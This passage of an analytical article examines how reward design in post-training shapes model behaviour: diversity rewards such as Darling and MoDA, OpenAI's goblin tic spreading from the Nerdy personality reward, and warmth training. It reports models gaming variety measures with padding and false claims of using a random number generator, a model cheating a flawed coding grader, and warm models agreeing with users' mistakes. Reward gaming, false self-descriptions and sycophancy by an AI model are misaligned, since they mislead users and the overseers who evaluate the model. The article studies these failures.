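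- **Learned equivalence** uses a classifier trained on human judgements of whether two replies amount to the same thing.

The last of these comes from *NoveltyBench* (2025), a benchmark of prompts with many good answers, such as a request to roll an imaginary 20-sided die. A classifier sorts a model's replies into groups with the same meaning, and the score is the number of groups. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that annotators compared 1,100 pairs of replies, and 1,000 of these pairs were used to train the classifier. It agreed with people on 79% of the remaining pairs, so the score is approximate.

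Li and colleagues found that training can make a model's answers less varied in meaning with little or no loss of variety in wording. Ordinary GRPO training on chat prompts cut the number of distinct answers from Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 5.28 to 2.08 per prompt, but its score for distinct four-word runs only fell from 93.9% to 92.8%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, that score rose from 91.7% to 94.6% while the number of distinct answers fell from 2.95 to 2.31.

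Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful loss of variety after reinforcement learning when they used a different measure of meaning, based on whether sentences from two summaries imply or contradict each other. This is not very surprising, since accurate summaries of the same post should rarely contradict each other.

### Preferring the rarer good answer

Lanchantin and colleagues' Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) changes how developers choose pairs for DPO but keeps the DPO loss the same. Developers often pair the highest- and lowest-scoring replies in a pool. DivPO instead pairs the most unusual reply from a high-scoring group with the most typical reply from a low-scoring group.

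In one test, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The original model chose "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. Making its sampling more random did not help, because quality fell sharply. Ordinary DPO made the people less varied, even though it trained the model only to prefer valid formatting. DivPO increased the share of unique answers by up to 30% over the original model and up to 45.6% over DPO.

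### Multiplying quality by difference

Darling, short for Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning, is the method that Li and colleagues developed at Meta. The policy writes eight replies to a prompt, and a classifier trained on the NoveltyBench annotations decides which of them are equivalent. A reply's diversity is the share of the other replies that differ from it in meaning. The reward is

r = quality × diversity

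Training then uses GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation.

In Li and colleagues' example, the policy writes four jokes about programming, and two of them rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each bug joke differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity is 2/3, while the other two jokes have a diversity of 1. The quality scores in the table are invented, and the last joke is assumed to be nonsense.

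| Reply | Quality | Diversity | Quality × diversity | Quality + 30 × diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each bug joke | 9 | 2/3 | 6 | 29 |
| A different good joke | 8 | 1 | 8 | 38 |
| Nonsense | 1 | 1 | 1 | 31 |

Rewarding quality alone would favour the bug jokes. Multiplying quality by diversity ranks the good joke that differs from them first and keeps the nonsense last, because a low-quality reply gains little from being unusual. Adding diversity to quality instead gives the nonsense as large a bonus as that good joke. With a diversity weight of 30, the nonsense scores higher than the bug jokes, though any weight below 24 would avoid this.

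Multiplying quality by difference also weights one against the other, because the result depends on where zero falls on the quality scale. In a Bradley–Terry reward model, only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 100 to every quality score would leave the model's predictions unchanged. But each bug joke would then get a reward of 109 × 2/3, or about 73, and the nonsense would get 101. Multiplication works as intended only if bad replies score close to zero.

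Adding the two signals instead of multiplying them made little difference to Darling's results. When Li and colleagues put both signals on the same scale and added them, the number of distinct answers was 5.23, compared with 5.49 for multiplication. Win rates on creative writing were 69.2% and 68.8%, respectively.

### Creative writing and instruction following

Li and colleagues trained the Llama models on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o judged the responses to AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, and to the creative-writing half of Arena-Hard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the responses to EQ-Bench, which has 32 creative-writing prompts.

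| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, creative writing | EQ-Bench rating | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 7.1% | 636 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 659 | 2.08 |
| GRPO without the division | 52.6% | 68.1% | not reported | 2.28 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 54.4% | 639 | 4.34 |
| Darling | 55.2% | 68.8% | 905 | 5.49 |

Li and colleagues mainly compare Darling with ordinary GRPO, but Darling also drops the division, so GRPO without the division is the fairer baseline. Against that baseline, rewarding diversity raises the AlpacaEval win rate by less than three points and makes almost no difference on Arena-Hard. Its main effect is to more than double the number of distinct answers, which brings the model back to slightly above where it started. The larger Llama model rose from 2.95 distinct answers to 4.26.

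The jump in EQ-Bench score is the strongest sign that variety also improved the writing. Darling's largest advantages over similarly rated models were in being interesting and original and in avoiding clichés. But no human readers compared the stories, and AI judges can overrate novelty, as GPT-4.1 did with jokes.

Some of the variety also comes from elaboration. In one example, a user asks for one place to buy a leather wallet, with no explanation. Before training with Darling, the 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" four times. Afterwards, it recommends Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, each time with a long explanation. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because they give different reasons.

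When asked to pick a number from 1 to 100, the untrained model answered 53 four times. The trained model answered 53 twice, 73 once and 67 once, and three of its four replies included the claim that it had used a cryptographically strong random number generator. This claim is false because a model that only writes text has no such generator. If the classifier treats a new explanation as a new answer, the policy can earn reward by adding an explanation.

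A simpler measure is even easier to exploit. Li and colleagues also trained models using distinct four-word sequences, instead of the classifier, to measure variety. The chat model did well with AI judges but gave only 3.59 distinct answers. A model trained this way on mathematics sometimes switched languages or kept writing after it had solved the problem. In one case it added notes on what it had learned and how hard the question was, which contained many new word sequences but no new mathematics.

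### Competition mathematics, and what "generalizes" means

For mathematics, Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on 10,000 problems, using a new classifier. The classifier learned from pairs of solutions that a Llama model had labelled according to whether they used different strategies. The quality score was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward multiplied this score by the score for difference, so a wrong solution received no reward however original it was.

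*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) tested which solutions should earn a reward for variety. Rewarding variety in all solutions, or only in wrong ones, sharply reduced accuracy and made the solutions extremely long. A length penalty fixed the length but not the accuracy. Rewarding variety only among correct solutions avoided both problems.

On four sets of competition problems, Darling raised the smaller model's accuracy on a single attempt from 23.4% with GRPO to 26.9%. The chance that at least one of 128 attempts was correct rose from 53.4% to 61.0% for the smaller model and from 60.0% to 70.2% for the larger one. Three of the four sets have only 30 problems each, but both models improved on all four when given 128 attempts. More varied attempts evidently reached solutions that ordinary GRPO missed.

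Li and colleagues write that Darling "generalizes" to both creative and mathematical tasks. This means the same method worked on both kinds of task, with different models, data and classifiers for each. They did not test whether a model trained for varied chat replies also finds more varied proofs, or whether models trained on mathematics write more varied stories.

The closest thing to such a test is the other half of Arena-Hard, which has difficult mathematics and coding prompts. The chat model trained with Darling won 31.1% of those comparisons, and the one trained with ordinary GRPO won 33.9%, a difference within the margin of error. There is no sign that rewarding variety in chat improved answers to technical questions, and nobody measured how varied those answers were.

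### Numbered roles that compete

Darling makes a model's answers more varied all the time, which is unhelpful for questions with one correct answer, such as Einstein's birthday. MoDA (Mode-Conditioned Diversity Alignment), the method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, is meant to let users switch variety on and off. During training, the system prompt gives the model one of six roles ("You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on). The model answers each prompt once in every role, and each reply gets a higher reward if it differs from the other five. Users can then add the role labels when they want variety and leave them out when they want an ordinary answer.

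The reward for reply i is

rᵢ = λq · qᵢ + λd · gᵢ · dᵢ + penalties

Here q is quality, g is a gate that is either 0 or 1, and d is diversity. Each part blocks a different way of earning reward without giving useful variety:

- **The gate** blocks replies that are unusual only because they are irrelevant or malformed. Before training, a reward model scores five replies from the starting model. The gate opens if the new reply's score is at least s_min + α · (s_max − s_mean), computed from those five scores. If they are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × (6 − 4) = 3.
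- **Nearest-neighbour distance** stops one odd reply from making a repetitive group look varied. A reply's diversity is half of one minus its cosine similarity to the most similar other reply. If six replies form three identical pairs, Darling would give each reply a diversity of 4/5, but MoDA gives each of them 0.
- **A cap on the quality reward** stops the policy from neglecting variety to polish answers that are already good. Quality passes through a tanh function, which levels off once a reply is far enough above the threshold.
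- **The penalties** discourage padding, switching languages and mentioning the role label. A reply in another language, or one that opens by announcing its role, could look different to a sentence encoder without containing a new idea.

The diversity weight was 100 and the quality weight 1, so among replies that pass the gate, reward depends mostly on how different they are. Without the gate, accuracy falls sharply. A version that added quality and diversity with a weight of 10 was right 5.7% of the time on general benchmarks when it had role labels, compared with 71.6% for MoDA.

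A weighted bonus can still work despite that failure. In role-playing tests, *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) found that a large enough weight on diversity improved its main measure of variety by more than 30% over GRPO, while quality stayed about the same. The safe weight evidently depends on how the quality and diversity signals are scaled.

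MoDA's defences also do not always work. When the researchers applied it to another model, GLM-4-9B, the model began adding needless preambles to its replies because the reward model gives higher scores to long answers. GLM-4-9B's quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.14 to about 2.7, and removing the preambles raised it only to 3.3.

### Forty shades of blue

The paper's title comes from a demonstration in which the researchers sampled 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue". The original Qwen3-8B gave 18 different shades, and MoDA gave 40. A prompting technique in which the model first writes a random string, as a source of randomness, gave 16.

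The published examples show both the benefit and the drawback. With role labels, MoDA answers the request for a well-received book with five titles besides *To Kill a Mockingbird*. But three of them are *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus* and *The Night Tiger*, and a fourth is *The Midnight Library*, so the model now seems to favor titles containing "night". When the researchers asked for a random reply to a chess opening, the original model always gave the same move. MoDA gave several, but one role proposed a second move for White instead of a reply by Black.

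The larger tests used three benchmarks that were not used in training and 100 held-out prompts from Infinite-Chat, a set of open-ended questions that also supplied a fifth of the training prompts. In HypoBench, the model proposes hypotheses that explain a dataset. In PreScience, it writes the title and abstract of a paper that might follow from earlier research. The table compares Qwen3-8B before and after MoDA, with role labels on and the model's written reasoning, or "thinking", turned off.

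| Test | Embedding distance | Discriminator | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite-Chat | 0.132 → 0.482 | 0.400 → 0.472 | not scored |
| NoveltyBench | 0.224 → 0.470 | 0.493 → 0.537 | 4.58 → 5.47 |
| HypoBench | 0.144 → 0.547 | 0.384 → 0.480 | 4.03 → 3.80 |
| PreScience | 0.155 → 0.176 | 0.431 → 0.440 | 4.25 → 3.96 |

MoDA also did much better than DivPO on Infinite-Chat, where DivPO's embedding distance was 0.274. The Vendi score, calculated from ten replies, was 4.40 for MoDA, 2.86 for DivPO and 1.83 for the original model.

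Variety carried over well to scientific hypotheses, with a small drop in quality, but hardly at all to research abstracts. One possible reason is that prompts in the PreScience benchmark include a set of earlier papers, which leaves less room for different answers. PreScience also scores quality by similarity to the paper that scientists went on to write, so it penalises a model for proposing other good ideas.

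The evidence that MoDA improves quality and variety together is stronger on NoveltyBench than on Infinite-Chat. Infinite-Chat has no quality score, so the researchers used accuracy on seven general benchmarks, measured with the role labels off. The result therefore combines the variety of one set of replies with the quality of another. NoveltyBench scores the quality of the varied replies themselves, and that score rose.

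The results were less favourable with thinking turned on. The embedding distance on Infinite-Chat reached 0.909, so replies to the same prompt were close to unrelated. On NoveltyBench, the distance rose from 0.258 to 0.800, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. Much of the extra variety no longer seems useful.

### Measuring variety in a way the reward did not

A policy could learn to score well on one measure of variety without becoming more varied in any way that matters to readers. MoDA's reward uses distances between sentence embeddings, and so do two of its three evaluation measures, the average embedding distance and the Vendi score. Those two measures therefore provide little independent evidence that the outputs became more varied.

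The discriminator is more independent, though it also works from sentence embeddings. It learned to predict whether two replies differ, using labels from a language-inference model that treated a pair as equivalent only if each reply implied the other. On Infinite-Chat, its score rose by 18% while embedding distance rose by 265%.

Those percentages exaggerate the disagreement, because the discriminator's scores span a narrower range. A version of MoDA rewarded only for diversity produced almost unrelated replies, with an embedding distance of 0.993, yet its discriminator score was only 0.656. MoDA moved about 28% of the way from the original model to this version on the discriminator, and 41% on embedding distance. On this scale, most of the gain remains when the discriminator replaces embedding distance as the measure.

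The increase in variety is less clear in other models. Training Llama 3.1 8B with MoDA raised its average embedding distance over the four tests from 0.312 to 0.390, but its average discriminator score stayed at 0.464. On HypoBench, the two measures moved in opposite directions. Some of the apparent variety in that model may show up only on the kind of measure that MoDA rewards.

Darling's reward classifier and the NoveltyBench scorer are different models, but they learned from the same human annotations and probably share some mistakes. The MoDA researchers provided a more independent check when they trained Qwen3-8B with Darling as a baseline. Embedding distance on NoveltyBench rose from 0.224 to 0.335, although Darling had not rewarded it. But the discriminator score fell slightly, from 0.493 to 0.480.

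Neither team asked people whether the replies seemed more varied. The 40 shades of blue are the easiest result to interpret, because anyone can count them, but they come from a single prompt.

### Leaving out the label

The MoDA researchers say that omitting the role label restores the model's standard behaviour. They base this on accuracy on the seven benchmarks, which cover mathematics, general knowledge, science, reading, common sense, truthfulness and instruction following. With thinking off and no labels, average accuracy rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, compared with 66.2% for DivPO.

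This shows that the training did no general damage, but not that the model returned to its original state. More than four-fifths of the gain came from two multiple-choice tests. Accuracy rose from 22.2% to 57.9% on TruthfulQA, and from 48.4% to 73.4% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The original model already scored 64.9% and 70.9% on these tests with thinking on, so MoDA may have taught it to answer such questions more carefully or in the expected format, rather than new knowledge. With thinking on, MoDA raised the overall average by only one point.

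The strongest evidence for the switch comes from failed versions of the method. The table shows average accuracy on the same benchmarks with and without role labels.

| Reward | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity only | 61.1% | 10.7% |
| Quality + 10 × diversity | 64.5% | 5.7% |
| Quality + 100 × diversity | 61.6% | 5.4% |
| MoDA | 73.2% | 71.6% |

The first three policies learned to write near-useless answers when the prompt included a role label, but without one they performed about as well as the original model, which scored 62.9%. A label can evidently confine even a severe change in behaviour to prompts that include it, at least on these benchmarks.

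The researchers did not measure variety with the labels off, so it is unclear whether the unlabelled model gives one standard answer or has also become more varied. If its answers had become more varied, extra attempts should help more on the benchmarks. The original model got 62.9% right on one attempt and 81.8% when one correct answer in five attempts was enough, a gap of 18.9 points, compared with 15.1 points for MoDA. The smaller gap gives no sign of extra variety, but a more accurate model also has less room to improve with extra attempts.

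The contribution of competition between roles is also uncertain. Giving the untrained model numbered roles raised its embedding distance only from 0.132 to 0.145, so the labels alone have little effect. In a shorter training run, MoDA reached 0.257, while a version that used "You are Role 1" for every reply reached 0.239. Most of the gain in that run therefore came from rewarding difference rather than from having several roles.

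The researchers tested the switch only with the trained labels and with no label. Developers often write system prompts such as "You are a patient tutor", which look much like "You are role 3". A model trained with MoDA might treat such a prompt as a cue to give an unusual answer. Similar spillover has occurred in ChatGPT, where a reward that OpenAI applied under one kind of prompt affected replies to others.

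## Playful language that spread: the goblins in ChatGPT

Until March 2026, ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality. This added a system prompt that described the model as "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and instructed it to undercut pretension with playful language. OpenAI also trained its models with a reward for this style, which it applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the reward happened to favour creature metaphors, and goblins began to appear in answers to people who had never chosen the personality.

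OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked the model's replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for the check to include those words. Both had become more common, but not alarmingly so.

GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase in goblin mentions, which a new investigation traced to the Nerdy personality. OpenAI withdrew Nerdy in mid-March. GPT-5.5 came out in April without it, but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had in its non-Nerdy replies. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collects phrases that users reported, including "sensible little goblin" and a remark that ovens are "filthy little goblins".

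### What OpenAI's figures show

After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the increase could be from one reply in a million or one in a thousand. The count also includes literal uses, such as when people ask about goblins in folklore and games. If 80 of every 100 earlier mentions were literal and that number stayed the same, a rise to 275 mentions would mean that metaphorical uses went from 20 to 195, almost ten times as many. Something changed around GPT-5.1, but these figures don't show what caused it.

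Goblin mentions were concentrated in Nerdy, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. But the Nerdy prompt asks for playful language, and people who choose it may talk more about fantasy games, so some concentration would be likely even without a faulty reward. The prompt can't explain the third of mentions that came from outside Nerdy.

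OpenAI then audited its rewards. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare replies written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward stood out because it gave the replies with those words higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets.

That percentage counts datasets, so a dataset with a tiny average advantage counts as much as one with a large advantage. Even a tiny advantage could matter, because some training algorithms amplify small preferences, but OpenAI doesn't name the algorithm it used. It also doesn't give the number of datasets. The smallest number consistent with the percentage is 21, with 16 positive. If each dataset were equally likely to be positive or not, at least 16 of 21 would be positive about one time in 75.

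The comparison also doesn't show whether the reward favoured the word "goblin" or the playfulness of the replies containing it, since those replies were probably more playful throughout. Replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" in the same reply and scoring it again would settle this, much as Larson tested predicted laughter by adding "Haha!" to stored replies. It's also unclear who or what gave the scores. Mother Jones attributes them to human evaluators, but OpenAI's account mentions none.

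The most direct evidence of spillover comes from tracking the words during training, in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt. As mentions rose in samples with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it.

Goblin mentions can be heavily concentrated in one personality even if the habit has spread to the others at the same proportional rate. Suppose, as an invented example, that mentions rise from 2 to 20 per thousand replies with the Nerdy prompt, and from 25 to 250 per million without it. Both rates are ten times higher, but the first has risen by 18 mentions per thousand replies and the second by only 0.225. If 2.5% of a million replies are Nerdy, those 25,000 replies contain 500 goblin mentions and the other 975,000 contain about 244. Nerdy then accounts for 67% of the total, very close to the real figure.

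Training that made the word itself more likely, whatever the prompt, would also produce equal proportions. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and adding δ to that score multiplies the token's odds by exp(δ). If training adds 2.3 to the score of "goblin" under every prompt, the odds always become about ten times higher, however rare the word was to begin with. A model that had learned to mention goblins only when the Nerdy prompt was present would not mention them more often without it.

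Both rates could have risen without any transfer if some other reward, applied under all prompts, favoured goblins too. The audit makes this less likely, since the Nerdy reward was the one that stood out, but OpenAI doesn't report a training run without that reward.

### Very unequal growth in real conversations

OpenAI's figures for actual use look quite different from its figures for training. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives the change in goblin mentions from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 for several personalities:

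| Personality | Change in goblin mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | fell |

Goblin mentions became about 40 times as common in the Nerdy personality and 1.6 times as common in Default. Assuming each personality's share of use was stable and mentions outside Nerdy grew at the same rate as in Default, Nerdy's share of all goblin mentions rose from about 8% to two-thirds.

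The two sets of figures don't strictly contradict each other, because one comes from samples taken during training and the other compares two finished models. Later training may have made ordinary replies plainer again, and the samples without the Nerdy prompt may have included other playful prompts. But "nearly the same relative proportion" is a poor description of what users saw.

The order of the table suggests that the habit spread most to the personalities most like Nerdy. But Quirky and Friendly may have had their own rewards with a similar bias, in which case part of their increase came from direct training rather than spillover.

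### Rival explanations

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* tested five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 the day after the Codex instruction became widely known, before OpenAI had explained it. When each model was asked ten times what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 mentioned goblins once each and the three later models never did. When asked for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten and GPT-5.5 never did. The paper took these results as evidence against a general effect of human-feedback training, and leaned towards explaining the goblins as a weak tendency that coding personas sometimes bring out.

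The test was too small to find a rare habit. Even if one reply in 100 contained a goblin, ten replies would contain none about 90% of the time. The prompts also asked for creatures and words, whereas the habit was to use goblins in metaphors about other things. Larger samples did show the increase. According to Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’*, the voting site Arena found that GPT-5.5 used words such as "gremlin" and "troll" more often in Arena's traffic, where the model had no instruction against them.

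The author was probably right that persona matters, though. One reader of the post asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour and told it the goblins were welcome, and they then appeared in every other reply.

A commenter in an earlier discussion, *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, suggested that such metaphors are efficient. Engineers have long talked about gremlins in the machine, and the word conveys "hidden and unpredictable" in two syllables. This may well be why the models had the metaphor available, and a reward for nerdy language could easily reinforce it. But it doesn't explain why the models mentioned goblins more often from one version to the next.

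ChatGPT's overuse of "delve" is an earlier case of a favoured word that came out of post-training. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the overuse doesn't seem to come from the model's architecture or its training data, and a later study of a Llama model tied such overuse more directly to learning from human feedback. The goblin case is unusual because the developer traced it to a particular reward.

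### Shared weights or recycled answers

The habit could have spread beyond the Nerdy condition in two ways. The first is through reinforcement learning itself. The same weights produce every reply, so an update that makes "goblin" more likely after the Nerdy prompt can also make it more likely after other prompts. The Nerdy reward did not score those other replies, so it did not penalize goblins in them. Such spread isn't inevitable, since MoDA's role labels largely confined even a severe change in behaviour to prompts that carried them.

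The other route is later supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers often reuse a model's outputs as training examples. If rewarded replies contain goblins, the model mentions goblins more often, some of those replies end up in the SFT data, and the next model learns to imitate them. If that model then trains with the same reward, the cycle repeats from a higher starting rate of goblin mentions. OpenAI describes this feedback loop and found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5.

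The tracking during training favours shared weights as the explanation, because creature mentions without the Nerdy prompt rose during reinforcement learning. The search of the SFT data shows only that the habit could also have spread through that data. OpenAI doesn't report what fraction of the examples contained creatures, or how a model trained without those examples would have behaved. The increase in GPT-5.5 fits either explanation, since its training began before anyone had identified the faulty reward.

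Four training runs from the same starting model could separate the two. After each, researchers would count goblins in replies without the Nerdy prompt.

| Nerdy reward | Creature examples in SFT data | What extra goblins would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| On | Removed | Spread through shared weights |
| Off | Kept | Spread through recycled answers |
| On | Kept | Both, and any extra effect of combining them |
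| Off | Removed | Some other cause |

The runs would also have to control which prompt accompanies the recycled answers. If OpenAI kept the Nerdy prompt attached, SFT would teach the model to mention goblins when that prompt is present, and the habit could spread to other prompts only through shared weights. If OpenAI removed the prompt or replaced it with an ordinary one, SFT would directly teach the model to mention goblins in normal conversation. OpenAI doesn't report which it did.

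### Teaching a model about goblins on purpose

The case inspired an experiment that shows how much the prompt matters. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used SFT to teach two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, to mention goblins in answers to everyday requests. They repeated the training with different system prompts, then measured how often goblins appeared under prompts not used in training.

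When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0% of replies under the training prompt and 39.4% under others, and Llama in 60.1% and 50.5%. When the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was largely limited to that sentence, with a goblin rate 61.9 percentage points higher than under other prompts. Recycled answers that kept their Nerdy prompt might therefore have done little by themselves to spread the habit.

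Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by proposing that every model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays unless told otherwise, which also influences its behaviour in other roles. They suggest that training under a prompt close to this default changes something all the roles share. To test this, they measured, before training, how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its usual state. Across 15 prompts and four trained behaviours, greater distance correlated with narrower spread, at an average of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

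Earlier training also affected how far the habit spread. When the researchers taught goblins under three distinctive prompts, the habit appeared in 63.8% of replies under the training prompt and 0.4% under others. When they first taught it with no system prompt and then trained under the three prompts, the rates were 72.8% and 68.0%. The first stage alone had brought the rate under other prompts to 46.4%, so the second stage added more than 20 points, though it had barely spread the habit when done by itself. This is close to what OpenAI's feedback loop would do if goblins entered the ordinary SFT data and the next model then had more Nerdy training.

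Recycled answers may not have been the main route. Every example in this SFT data contained a goblin, which is unlikely to be true of any dataset at OpenAI, and reinforcement learning may spread habits differently. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen under an expert-programmer prompt, and the model learned to cheat a flawed grader. It cheated in 49.8% of replies under that prompt and in 42–55% under three others, although nobody had recycled its outputs. Cheating at coding is very different from mentioning goblins, but the result shows that a habit can spread from one prompt to others through shared weights alone.

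### Confining a style to its prompt

A developer who wants a playful personality needs some way to keep it from changing the others. The usual KL penalty applies to the prompts used in training, so it holds back the wanted style along with everything else. Zhao and colleagues instead apply the penalty under the default prompt, where nothing should change:

loss = task loss under the training prompt + KL( original ‖ trained ) under the default prompt

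When the models were trained to mention goblins under the helpful-assistant prompt with this addition, Qwen's goblin rate under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5% and Llama's from 50.5% to 6.1%. Under the training prompt, both rates rose slightly.

Mixing in ordinary replies from the original model worked about as well, with rates of 4.0% and 5.4% under other prompts. Reusing a model's outputs can therefore limit a habit or spread it, depending on whether developers collect them before or after the habit appears.

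The penalty may not let reinforcement learning teach a style under only one prompt. In the coding experiment, a version of it nearly eliminated cheating under every prompt, including the one used in training. That was the desired result for cheating, but the same effect on a Nerdy reward might make the Nerdy personality less playful than intended.

### OpenAI's repairs

After OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, users quickly saw fewer mentions of goblins. Nerdy had accounted for two-thirds of the mentions, so dropping its prompt could reduce them without any change to the model's weights. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of its data. Its search had found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

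These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI employees noticed goblins while testing it in Codex, the company added an instruction to the Codex prompt not to mention any of these creatures, or other animals, unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The instruction appeared twice, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. Cdr.cz's *Zákaz trollů, goblinů a holubů. Interní pravidla OpenAI zní jako pořádná satira* points out that the same prompt also contains an instruction to be playful and curious, much like the Nerdy prompt. If a habit is strongest under prompts like the one used to train it, goblins were likely to return in Codex.

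PC Gamer calls the instruction a band-aid, which is fair for Codex. The instruction doesn't change GPT-5.5's weights, and OpenAI published a command that removes it for users who want the goblins back. The changes to the reward and the data are meant to address the cause, but OpenAI's account gives no figures for a model trained entirely after them, so readers can't tell from it whether they worked.

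The case was also unusually easy to investigate, because the tic was a noun that anyone could search for. *The goblins are the paperclips* argues that most spillover will be harder to find, such as a change in how a model formats its answers or frames an ambiguous question. Someone has to suspect a particular feature before running an audit like OpenAI's. Developers could instead check every common word and phrase for an association with higher reward, but they would still miss changes that don't involve wording.

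ChatGPT's habit may involve more than the word "goblin". Mother Jones quotes four phrases that users reported, and the last, "Tragic little digital swamp creature", doesn't mention a goblin. All four contain the word "little", which a filter for creature names wouldn't remove.

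## Effects on conduct as well as tone

Mentioning a goblin where it doesn't belong does little harm if the rest of the answer is correct. A change in style is more serious if the model also makes more mistakes or treats people differently, and the sixth test of transfer is whether this happens. The political training that changed how Qwen valued different groups of people suggests that it can. Studies of warmth, good judgement and a simple game examine this more directly, though the warmth study did not use reinforcement learning.

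### Warm models that make more mistakes

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warmer: two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-Small, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They collected 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite each one in the voice of a close, supportive friend without changing the facts. They then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the five models to imitate the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

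The researchers put the same questions to the original and warm versions of each model. All the questions had known answers.

| Test | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories (Disinfo) | 5.4 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and warmth training raised them by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London". Agreeing with users whether or not they are right is called sycophancy. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is larger than most of these averages.

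The most important control was training Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o to be cold, using the same replies rewritten in a direct, unemotional style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't by itself make a model less accurate.

The cold models also help to rule out mistakes in the training data as the cause of the warm models' lower accuracy. According to an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the cold replies were made by removing the warmth from the warm ones. If GPT-4o had introduced false facts while adding warmth, the cold replies would probably have kept many of them, and the cold models would have become less accurate too.

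The warm models made more errors even though they largely kept their general ability. They did about as well as the originals on a mathematics test and, except for the smaller Llama, on a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only to 6.99 points.

The training may have changed more than tone. GPT-4o wrote the warm replies under instructions to validate the user's feelings and offer reassurance, which is close to agreeing. But errors also rose on questions where the user had expressed no belief or feeling, so a habit of agreeing can't fully explain the increase.

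### What this implies for a warmth reward

Ibrahim and colleagues showed that tone and accuracy can be linked, but they used SFT, so their results don't show that reinforcement learning links them. The two methods can have different side effects. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared them on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, using only mathematics data. The versions trained with reinforcement learning did well in other subjects, while those trained with SFT often lost general abilities.

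There is still reason to expect that rewarding warmth would cause the same problem. Ibrahim and colleagues also gave three of the original models a system prompt asking for warmth, without training them. Accuracy fell less consistently than after fine-tuning, but when users stated false beliefs, errors rose by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama. These models evidently had some link between warmth and inaccuracy before the warmth training, and reinforcement learning would start from models that have this link.

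A reward that scores only warmth could strengthen a model's tendency to agree with users' mistakes. Suppose a judge gives 8 for warmth to a reply that agrees London is the capital of France, and 7 to one that gently corrects the user. Training would make the agreeable reply more likely, because the reward doesn't penalize the mistake. Multiplying warmth by 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one would reduce the agreeable reply's score to 0 and leave the correction's at 7. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but leave open whether that would preserve both.

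### Rewarding judgement instead of manner

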